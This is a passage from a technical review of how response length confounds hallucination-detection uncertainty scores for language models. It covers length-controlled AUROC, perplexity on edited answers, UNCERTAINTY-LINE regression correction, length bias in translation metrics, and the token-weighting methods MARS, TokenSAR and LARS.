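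A score based on attention weights gave a third result. For Llama-2-13B, its AUROC was 0.69 overall, but across the groups it rose with length from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.77, which is fairly useful. A single length-controlled average would hide this variation. Mistral showed no such trend.

With about 390 responses each, these groups are large enough to show a rise of that size. In the longest group for Llama-2-13B, 85 percent of responses are wrong and about 59 are right, so a useless measure could score anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58 by chance. Smaller differences between groups would therefore mean little.

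### Attention, hidden states and output probabilities

Dahlem and colleagues compared several kinds of score before and after controlling for length. Their models read true and false answers from benchmarks rather than writing their own.

Conductance, one of the attention scores, measures how easily the attention weights let information spread between parts of the text. It is low when attention concentrates on a few positions. For Pythia-160M, a small model, on HaluEval, controlling for length lowered the AUROC of conductance by 0.13 and that of scores based on the model's hidden states by about 0.09. The AUROC of the entropy of the output probabilities rose by about 0.01. The largest drop for any score was 0.28.

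This order agrees with the formulas, but we can't infer from the size of the drop which score is best afterwards. With length controlled, the attention features that worked had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.84, and the hidden-state features had the best or joint best result in 7 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, at 0.62 to 0.72. Output entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Its AUROC didn't drop because it hadn't depended on length, but in some cases it was close to chance.

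The attention results extended beyond very small models. On HaluEval, the two main attention features had length-controlled AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 for five newer models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B.

Trained probes are a harder case because they can learn to use length. Rathmayr and colleagues trained one on 15,090 labeled RAGTruth responses. A separate language model, the observer, processes the documents, the question and the finished response. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response and applies a logistic regression. With the largest observer (14 billion parameters), the probe's AUROC on 2,700 test responses was 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone.

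When each response was compared only with others in the same tenth of the length distribution, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881. This suggests that the probe depends very little on length, although it could have learned to use it.

Grouping responses by task lowered the probe's AUROC more than grouping them by length. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and the share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 17.8 percent in one to 64.3 percent in another, so a score can reach a higher AUROC just by separating the tasks. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the probe's AUROC within each task, the average was 0.859, a drop of 0.035, compared with a drop of 0.013 when they grouped by length. They also ran MiniCheck, a published model that checks whether a text supports a claim. Its AUROC was 0.663 on the mixed responses but only 0.490 to 0.605 within individual tasks.

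Differences between tasks also explain much of why length predicts errors on RAGTruth. Length predicted errors only in question answering, with an AUROC of 0.712, and was near chance within summarization (0.515) and data description (0.482). The strong result for token count in Agnimo and colleagues' study may therefore partly reflect which task each response came from. Grouping responses by length removes some of the difference between tasks, but only to the extent that the tasks produce responses of different lengths. Because Rathmayr and colleagues pooled the three tasks when they controlled for length, the small drop of 0.013 may understate how much the probe uses length in question answering.

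For reasoning models, *U-Space* proposes a score that multiplies alignment with directions for doubt by the mean token entropy of the reasoning. In the padding experiment, alignment changed only modestly and mean entropy fell. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the combined score beat established baselines both in the usual comparison and when length was controlled.

### Perplexity on edited answers

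The best results for a simple score at equal length come from *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*. The study gave four models questions with retrieved passages. Each model wrote a faithful answer and a version of it with one unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number. The researchers kept the changed version only if a judge agreed that the passages did not support it. They then matched the faithful and changed answers by word count, which left between 746 and 2,208 answers for each combination of model and dataset.

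Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 in all eight combinations. Length cannot explain this, because length alone performed close to chance in every matched sample. If anything, the matched design would understate the performance of a score that depends on length. Perplexity also did better than semantic entropy in six of the eight combinations.

The way the researchers made the wrong answers may explain some of perplexity's success. A model wrote each faithful answer from the question and the passages, and perplexity measures how probable the text is given that same input. The model wrote each changed answer after being told to insert something unsupported, but the researchers scored it without that instruction, so the changed words would tend to be improbable even if they were true. Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from editing alone by asking the model for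 a harmless change, such as a synonym or a correct extra detail, and scoring that version in the same way.

Perplexity did much worse on errors that models had made on their own. The study tested it on 875 question-answering responses from RAGTruth, where its AUROC averaged 0.584 over four scoring models and ranged from 0.515 to 0.615. Rathmayr and colleagues found a higher AUROC, 0.712, for length alone on RAGTruth's question-answering test responses, though the two samples may not be identical.

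Perplexity's drop in AUROC from above 0.8 on the edited answers to 0.584 on RAGTruth has several possible causes. The RAGTruth errors arose naturally, other models had written the responses, and the study describes length matching only for the edited answers. If long responses were wrong more often and perplexity fell with length, as it often does, the lack of length matching would make perplexity look worse than it is at equal length. The study presents the RAGTruth result as support for its controlled test, but an AUROC only slightly above chance is weak support for the much higher values on edited answers.

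Another test in the same study also used natural errors. The researchers gave the models only the best passage, which often lacked the necessary fact, and labeled their answers. In two of the combinations, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, so unsupported answers looked more certain than supported ones. Some of the models had apparently answered fluently from memory, without support from the passage. The lower figure is imprecise because only 7 of the 100 answers were supported, but even the top of its confidence interval is 0.398. With two passages, perplexity's AUROC was about 0.75 in both combinations. Even among responses of equal length, then, a score's performance on one kind of error may not predict its performance on another.

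### Where lengths do not overlap

A method can compare right and wrong responses of equal length only at lengths where both occur. Statisticians call this range the common support. HaluEval has very little of it because its wrong answers came from a different writer than its right answers. When Dahlem and colleagues divided its answers into four groups by length, the share of wrong answers ranged from a few percent in one group to about 99 percent in another.

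For example, suppose four groups of 100 responses, from shortest to longest, contain 3, 20, 78 and 99 wrong ones. There are 40,000 ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one, but only 3,706 of these pairs fall within a group, and 89 percent of those come from the two middle groups. The length-controlled AUROC would therefore mostly reflect responses of medium length and depend very little on the shortest and longest responses, which are half of the data.

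The ordinary AUROC is hardly more informative on such data. A score that ranked the four groups by length and ordered responses at random within each group would have an AUROC of 0.93. If it also ranked every pair within the groups perfectly, its AUROC would rise only to 0.98. The difference between being useless and being perfect at equal length would therefore be only 0.05. Dahlem and colleagues regard their HaluEval results as the most confounded of their three benchmarks, but the scores that worked best did so mainly on HaluEval.

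A limit on response length can also eliminate common support. Agnimo and colleagues could not form comparable length groups on LongWiki or NonExistentRefusal because so many responses had stopped at the maximum length. This did little harm on LongWiki, since the cut-off had already made the lengths equal. However, the results apply to responses cut off at 256 tokens, some of which might have contained further errors if the model had continued.

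Dividing the data into groups leaves fewer pairs to compare, but this barely reduces the precision of the estimate if right and wrong responses are equally common in every group, because the pairs between groups largely repeat information from the same responses. The estimate becomes less precise when the groups are imbalanced. In the opening example, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.04 over all pairs and 0.05 within the two groups. With the four groups above, it rises from about 0.03 to 0.05. A report of a length-controlled AUROC should therefore include the numbers of right and wrong responses in each group, so that readers can see which lengths the result depends on.

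### Directions chosen with the labels

Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether high or low values of each score should count as uncertain. Whenever a length-controlled AUROC was below 0.5, they reported one minus that value. They disclose this and present the results as a measure of whether a feature carries a signal, not of how well a finished detector would work.

This reversal raises the average AUROC of uninformative scores. With 100 right and 100 wrong responses, the average is 0.50 before the reversal and about 0.53 after it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all the methods had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. The test portion of that dataset has only about 245 answers, so uninformative scores could have produced much the same range.

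The direction also matters in practice because it changed between datasets. False answers had low conductance on HaluEval but somewhat higher conductance than true answers on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. A developer who fixed the direction on HaluEval and then used the score for medical questions would tend to flag true answers rather than false ones. Dahlem and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 labeled examples to set the direction and threshold for each new use.

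The direction sometimes changed with length within a single dataset. Conductance had the same direction in every length bin in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. If a score has an AUROC of 0.70 for short responses and 0.30 for long ones, the average over equally weighted bins is 0.50, so the score looks useless. Reversing it for long responses would give an AUROC of 0.70 for both. But with small bins, some reversals will occur by chance, so a researcher would need to confirm the pattern on new data before relying on it.

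### Wrong labels and hard questions

Comparing responses of equal length does not correct errors in their labels. Suppose a group of long responses has 50 right and 50 wrong ones, and an overlap label rejects 40 of the right ones at random because they contain extra words. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 in this group would have a measured AUROC of 0.67. If the score worked equally well on short responses and their labels were accurate, its measured AUROC there would be 0.80. A researcher might conclude that the score works less well on long responses, when only the labels are worse. The trend that Agnimo and colleagues found for the attention score cannot come from this fault, because people labeled the RAGTruth responses.

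Overlap labels can be biased even among responses of equal length, because they also depend on the length of the reference answer. At a ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.3, a correct 12-word response is labeled wrong if the reference has one word, but right if it contains a five-word reference. Among 12-word responses, the label "wrong" therefore partly reflects short references. An uncertainty score that happened to be higher for questions with short references would have an inflated AUROC, even though response length is constant. If only overlap labels are available, researchers should also match on reference length.

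Even when every label is right, controlling for length can hide some of a score's usefulness. If difficulty drives both length and errors, a comparison at equal length discards most of the credit a score should get for being higher on hard questions. In the opening example, checking the 100 responses with the highest scores would find 80 of the 100 errors. The score's 0.60 at equal length does not reflect this benefit, although checking the 100 longest responses would find the same 80 errors.

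Responses of equal length can answer questions of different difficulty. A model may give a one-line answer to an easy question and also to a hard one that it has misunderstood. A score that separates easy questions from hard ones would do well in a length-controlled test. The probe of Rathmayr and colleagues did well partly because it separated tasks. If the aim is to choose between several answers to one question, the test must compare answers of equal length to the same question.

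## Removing length from the score by regression

Comparing responses of equal length leaves out every pair whose lengths differ. Regression keeps all the pairs and changes the score instead. Vashurin and colleagues' method, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, works with any uncertainty score.

### Subtracting a fitted line

The researchers start with a training set of responses, each with a length |*y*| and an uncertainty score *u*. They fit the straight line that predicts the score from length with the smallest squared error:

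$$\hat{u} = \alpha|y| + \beta.$$

For each new response, they subtract the line's prediction:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}.$$

A positive result means the response is more uncertain than usual for its length. This version needs no labels. The invented example below fits the line *û* = 0.06|*y*| + 2 to four responses and then corrects the scores of the same four.

| Tokens | Score | Prediction from length | Corrected score | Quality |
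|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The original score rates the 40-token response as more uncertain than the 10-token one, although the 40-token response has higher quality. The correction reverses their order, and the corrected scores rank all four responses correctly.

UNCERTAINTY-LINE can stop length from distorting comparisons between short and long responses, but it can't help a score find errors among responses of exactly the same length. It subtracts the same amount from each of those responses, so their order and the score's AUROC among them don't change.

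### The prediction-rejection ratio

Translations are better or worse rather than right or wrong, so Vashurin and colleagues use a measure that accepts any quality score. They reject the most uncertain response, then the next most uncertain, and so on, and plot the average quality of the responses that remain. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under this curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst response first:

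$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and a random one has a PRR of 0. In the example, the average quality is 0.65 before any rejection. With the original score, it becomes 0.77, 0.75 and 0.90 after one, two and three rejections. With the oracle, it becomes 0.77, 0.85 and 0.90, and random rejection keeps it at 0.65 on average. If we approximate the area by the mean of the four values, the PRR is 0.82 before the correction and 1 after it.

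### Results on translation

The experiments used the eight translation datasets, the XSum summaries and the GSM8K mathematics problems described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B did all the tasks, and EuroLLM 9B did only translation. Three trained metrics (Comet, XComet and MetricX) rated the translations. AlignScore rated the summaries, and the mathematics answers were scored as right or wrong. The table gives the average change in PRR after the correction. The last two columns use a different version of the method, explained below.

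| Score | Translation, Comet | Translation, XComet | Translation, MetricX | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (negative log) | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Negative log-probability, averaged over samples | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
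| The same, divided by length | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Difference in wording between samples | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Perplexity and mean token entropy improved on every task. Both already average over tokens, but they still fell with length, as earlier sections described. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) gives one reason this can happen. In the responses it analyzed, later tokens had higher log-probabilities than earlier ones, so a long response gets a higher average than a short one even if its early tokens are just as uncertain.

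The correction also helped when a developer could choose among all six scores. For Llama's translations rated by Comet, mean token entropy was the best corrected score on all eight datasets, and it beat the best uncorrected score on each by 0.02 to 0.14.

Some losses don't show in the averages. Under Comet, the correction lowered the PRR of the wording score in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. This score depends little on length in translation, so there is little length effect for a fitted line to remove.

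With XComet ratings, the correction lowered the PRR of mean token entropy by up to 0.03 in five combinations, all with Finnish or Lithuanian as the source language. In those combinations, ratings rose with length and mean token entropy fell, so the correction may have removed a useful signal. But the 2019 Russian dataset showed the same trends, and there the correction raised the PRR by 0.10 to 0.19. The slopes of ratings and entropy against length are therefore not enough to predict whether the correction will help.

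### Adding the quality trend back

Removing the whole trend would discard useful information on tasks where longer responses really are better or worse. For XSum and GSM8K, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit another line, which predicts quality from length:

$$\hat{q} = \delta|y| + \gamma.$$

This needs a training set with quality labels. They then subtract the predicted quality as well:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}.$$

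Suppose accuracy falls by 0.01 with each additional token. If a 40-token response and a 10-token response are equally uncertain for their lengths, the longer one's corrected score is now 0.3 higher. The result depends on the units of *u* and *q*, so they need comparable scales, but the method's description includes no scaling step.

Apart from a constant, the formula equals *u* − (*α* + *δ*)|*y*|. The labeled version therefore replaces the score's length trend with quality's length trend. When the score rises with length less steeply than errors do, the correction adds a positive multiple of length to the score.

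This could explain the GSM8K results. The next table shows estimates of how much length the labeled version adds to each score, based on the slopes that Vashurin and colleagues measured on normalized scales. A negative number means it removes some.

| Score | Length added: Llama, Gemma | Change in PRR: Llama, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.39, 0.29 | +0.08, +0.11 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.38, 0.28 | +0.06, +0.11 |
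| Averaged negative log-probability, divided by length | 0.18, 0.11 | +0.02, +0.01 |
| Difference in wording between samples | 0.06, −0.09 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Averaged negative log-probability | 0.00, −0.08 | 0.00, +0.01 |
| Sequence probability | −0.14, −0.13 | +0.01, 0.00 |

Only the two scores to which the regression adjustment added a large amount of length improved by more than 0.02. The gain for perplexity is therefore good evidence that perplexity and length together predict errors better than perplexity alone, but weak evidence that removing a length bias helped.

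Vashurin and colleagues do not compare any corrected score with length alone. That comparison matters on GSM8K because length alone predicted errors well on the open-ended mathematics problems that Althoubi tested. A fair test would also include an ordinary regression, fitted on the same labels, that predicts correctness from the original score and length. If this regression did as well as the labeled version, subtracting one line and adding another would be unnecessary.

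The gains were also small for a developer who could pick the best score. On GSM8K, the best PRR rose from 0.36 to 0.40 for Llama and from 0.39 to 0.40 for Gemma. On XSum, it stayed at 0.37 for Llama and rose from 0.35 to 0.38 for Gemma.

The paper acknowledges that choosing between the versions requires some knowledge of how quality varies with length. On a new task, a developer needs labeled responses to learn this, even if the unlabeled version turns out to be appropriate.

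### What a straight line leaves behind

Subtracting a best-fitting line from the scores removes only a straight-line trend with length. If every response has one doubtful token, log perplexity falls with length *L* in proportion to 1/*L*, which is a curve. Suppose four responses of 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens have scores of exactly 1/*L*. After subtracting the line, their scores are 0.05, −0.03, −0.04 and 0.02. The shortest and longest responses now look more uncertain than the middle two, although the four differ only in length.

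Vashurin and colleagues tried quadratic and cubic curves. The table gives the PRR for Llama under Comet, averaged over the eight translation datasets.

| Score | Original | Line | Squared term | Squared and cubed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

They conclude that a line is a reasonable first correction, and on these datasets the more flexible curves rarely did much better. Strangely, a curve with a squared term lost most of the gain for perplexity and mean token entropy, even though it fits the training data at least as well as a line. The curve may have predicted poorly at unusual lengths, or the line may have left some dependence on length that happened to correlate with quality. PRR alone can't separate these explanations because it measures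 how well a score ranks quality, not how much the score still depends on length.

Length can also affect how widely a score varies. Sequence log-probability is a sum of one term per token, so its spread usually grows with length. If the terms vary independently, the spread for 100-token responses is about 3.2 times that for 10-token responses. Subtracting the fitted regression line centers both groups on zero but leaves the difference in spread. With equal numbers of 10-token and 100-token responses and normally distributed scores, about 98 percent of the most uncertain tenth would be 100-token responses, even though the corrected score is uncorrelated with length. Dividing each corrected score by the usual spread at its length would fix this.

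A line fitted on one dataset may also be wrong for another. Even among the translation datasets, the slope for sequence probability varied about threefold. *The Illusion of Progress* found that perplexity rose with length for Llama and fell for Mistral, so using Llama's line for Mistral would make the bias worse. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring dependence of uncertainty scores on length. A developer should therefore refit the line for every model, task and prompt. If the fit doesn't use labels, this takes little work because it needs only a new batch of responses.

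### Are the translation metrics neutral about length?

The unlabeled version assumes that translation quality does not depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues support this by saying that most of the slopes for their three metrics are not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes they report have p-values below 0.05. With 2,000 translations per dataset, even a very small slope can be significant, so the better argument for the assumption is that the slopes are mostly shallow.

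That argument depends on the metrics being unbiased. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested metrics that rate a translation without a human reference in *Penalizing Length*. They took professional translations from English into ten languages, treated these translations as free of errors, and extended each passage from one segment (one or two sentences) to five. All six metrics rated the longer passages lower in every language. The rating from the reference-free version of MetricX fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100, the same drop that one or two minor errors would cause.

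They trace MetricX's bias to its training data, which contained few long error-free translations, so the metric learned to associate length with mistakes. Training a version to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias, but using a larger model did not reliably do so.

The same study also compared short and long translations of the same text, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had both judged equal in quality. For translation into English, the direction that Vashurin and colleagues used, reference-free MetricX rated the shorter version better 51.9 percent of the time and a smaller version of XComet did so 53.5 percent of the time, both close to the 50 percent expected without a length bias. But translations in the UNCERTAINTY-LINE experiments differ in length mainly because their source sentences do, so the test with growing passages resembles those experiments more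 closely.

The datasets in the UNCERTAINTY-LINE experiments include human references, and Zhang and colleagues found that length bias was weaker, though still present, in the version of MetricX that uses references. Most of the source texts were also much shorter than five segments, so the bias in these experiments is probably smaller than in the passage test.

If the metric is still biased against long translations, it favors uncertainty scores that rise with length, just as overlap labels do. Before the correction, sequence probability would then look better than it is, so its reported gain would be too small. Perplexity and mean token entropy would look worse than they are because they fall with length, and their reported gains would be too large. Human ratings of some short and long translations would show whether this bias matters.

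Santilli and colleagues found no length bias in AlignScore, but they tested it only on one-sentence answers. AlignScore rises slightly with summary length, so it is unclear whether longer summaries are better or the metric is biased by length.

### Giving more weight to important tokens

Regression corrects a score after it has been calculated, but other researchers change how the score combines tokens. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured how much removing each token changed an answer's meaning. In answers to conversational questions, tokens that hardly affected the meaning contributed most of the total uncertainty.

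Their token-level score, TokenSAR, weights each token's negative log-probability by its relevance, *r*ᵢ:

$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\,(-\log p_i).$$

The weights add up to one, which is partly meant to reduce the effect of length. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, use a weight that is half ordinary length normalization and half importance:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{v_i}{2},$$

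where the importances *v*ᵢ also add up to one. A small language model estimates them for whole phrases, based on how much removing a phrase would affect the answer to the question.

MARS and TokenSAR both reduce the dilution that affects perplexity, but they do not necessarily remove it. In the earlier example, a year has a probability of 0.3 and every other token has a probability of 0.99. Suppose MARS gives all the importance to the year, while TokenSAR gives the year a relevance of 0.5 and each other token a relevance of 0.02.

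| Score | Answer of 3 tokens | Answer of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| MARS | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| TokenSAR | 1.12 | 0.69 |

MARS, TokenSAR and log perplexity all still make the longer answer look more certain, but MARS falls by only 21 percent and TokenSAR by 38 percent, while log perplexity falls by 83 percent. MARS still depends partly on length because half of its weight comes from ordinary averaging. TokenSAR does because many slightly relevant tokens together take a substantial share of the weight.

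In tests with five models and three question-answering datasets, replacing length normalization with MARS raised the AUROC of the single-response score by an average of 0.028. The same change raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 0.015. The labels came from a judge, so the length penalty in overlap labels doesn't explain the gains. On medical questions, which needed answers of several sentences, the AUROC of the single-response score rose by only 0.005. The experiments compare MARS with other uncertainty scores but not with length, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from handling length better.

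Duan and colleagues also propose SentSAR, which lowers the uncertainty of a sampled answer when other samples resemble it. It uses ordinary sequence probabilities, so the score again depends on length. Suppose five samples have the same meaning but different wording, and every token has a probability of 0.9. With a scaling constant of 1, SentSAR is −1.08 if the answers have 5 tokens and 0.50 if they have 20, a difference due entirely to length.

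The labels in the original tests may have favored this dependence on length. Duan and colleagues labeled answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. Across four chat models and two datasets, SentSAR had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.675 for an average of summed negative log-probabilities and 0.644 for the length-normalized version of that average. Overlap labels tend to inflate the AUROC of scores that rise with length, as the first two do, so part of their lead over the normalized version may come from the labels.

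SentSAR did less well in *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems in which several models discuss a question. *UMAS* labelled answers by checking the extracted final answer for an exact match, or by running the program for coding tasks. Across 20 combinations of system, model and dataset, SentSAR had an average AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.621 for sequence probability and 0.560 for perplexity. SentSAR's earlier lead over sequence probability therefore does not hold everywhere, but the tasks changed along with the labels, so this result does not prove that ROUGE-L caused that lead.

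### Learning the score from labeled answers

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) introduces LARS, which combines token probabilities using a trained model instead of a chosen formula. LARS uses a small language model with 125 million parameters. The model's input is the question and the answer, with a code after each answer token for that token's probability. It learns to predict whether a judge marked the answer right or wrong.

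On TriviaQA answers from Llama-2-7B, LARS had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.751 for MARS, 0.747 for TokenSAR and 0.697 for length normalization. For Llama-2-13B, however, the study found that MARS did slightly worse than length normalization on all three question-answering datasets.

LARS can learn any relationship between length and error in its training data, because it takes the whole answer as input. To see what it relies on, Yaldiz and colleagues trained one version on the text alone and another on the probabilities alone. Their AUROCs were 0.750 and 0.721, compared with 0.851 for the full method, so combining the two inputs helps a lot. But both the text and the list of probabilities reveal the answer's length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.851 comes from length. Reporting the AUROC of length alone on the same answers, and of LARS among answers of equal length,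 would show this.

A learned score may also transfer poorly. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on two sets of short factual questions and tested it on GSM8K. For Llama-3-8B, its AUROC was 0.684, compared with 0.836 after training on GSM8K and 0.719 for TokenSAR, which needs no labels. They suggest that LARS had adapted to answers that are names, whereas GSM8K answers are numbers. If a score learned how length relates to uncertainty from short factual answers, it could fail in the same way, because worked solutions are long for different reasons. For the other four models, the transferred LARS still outperformed MARS, TokenSAR and length normalization on the single-response score, except that it nearly tied with TokenSAR for two of them.
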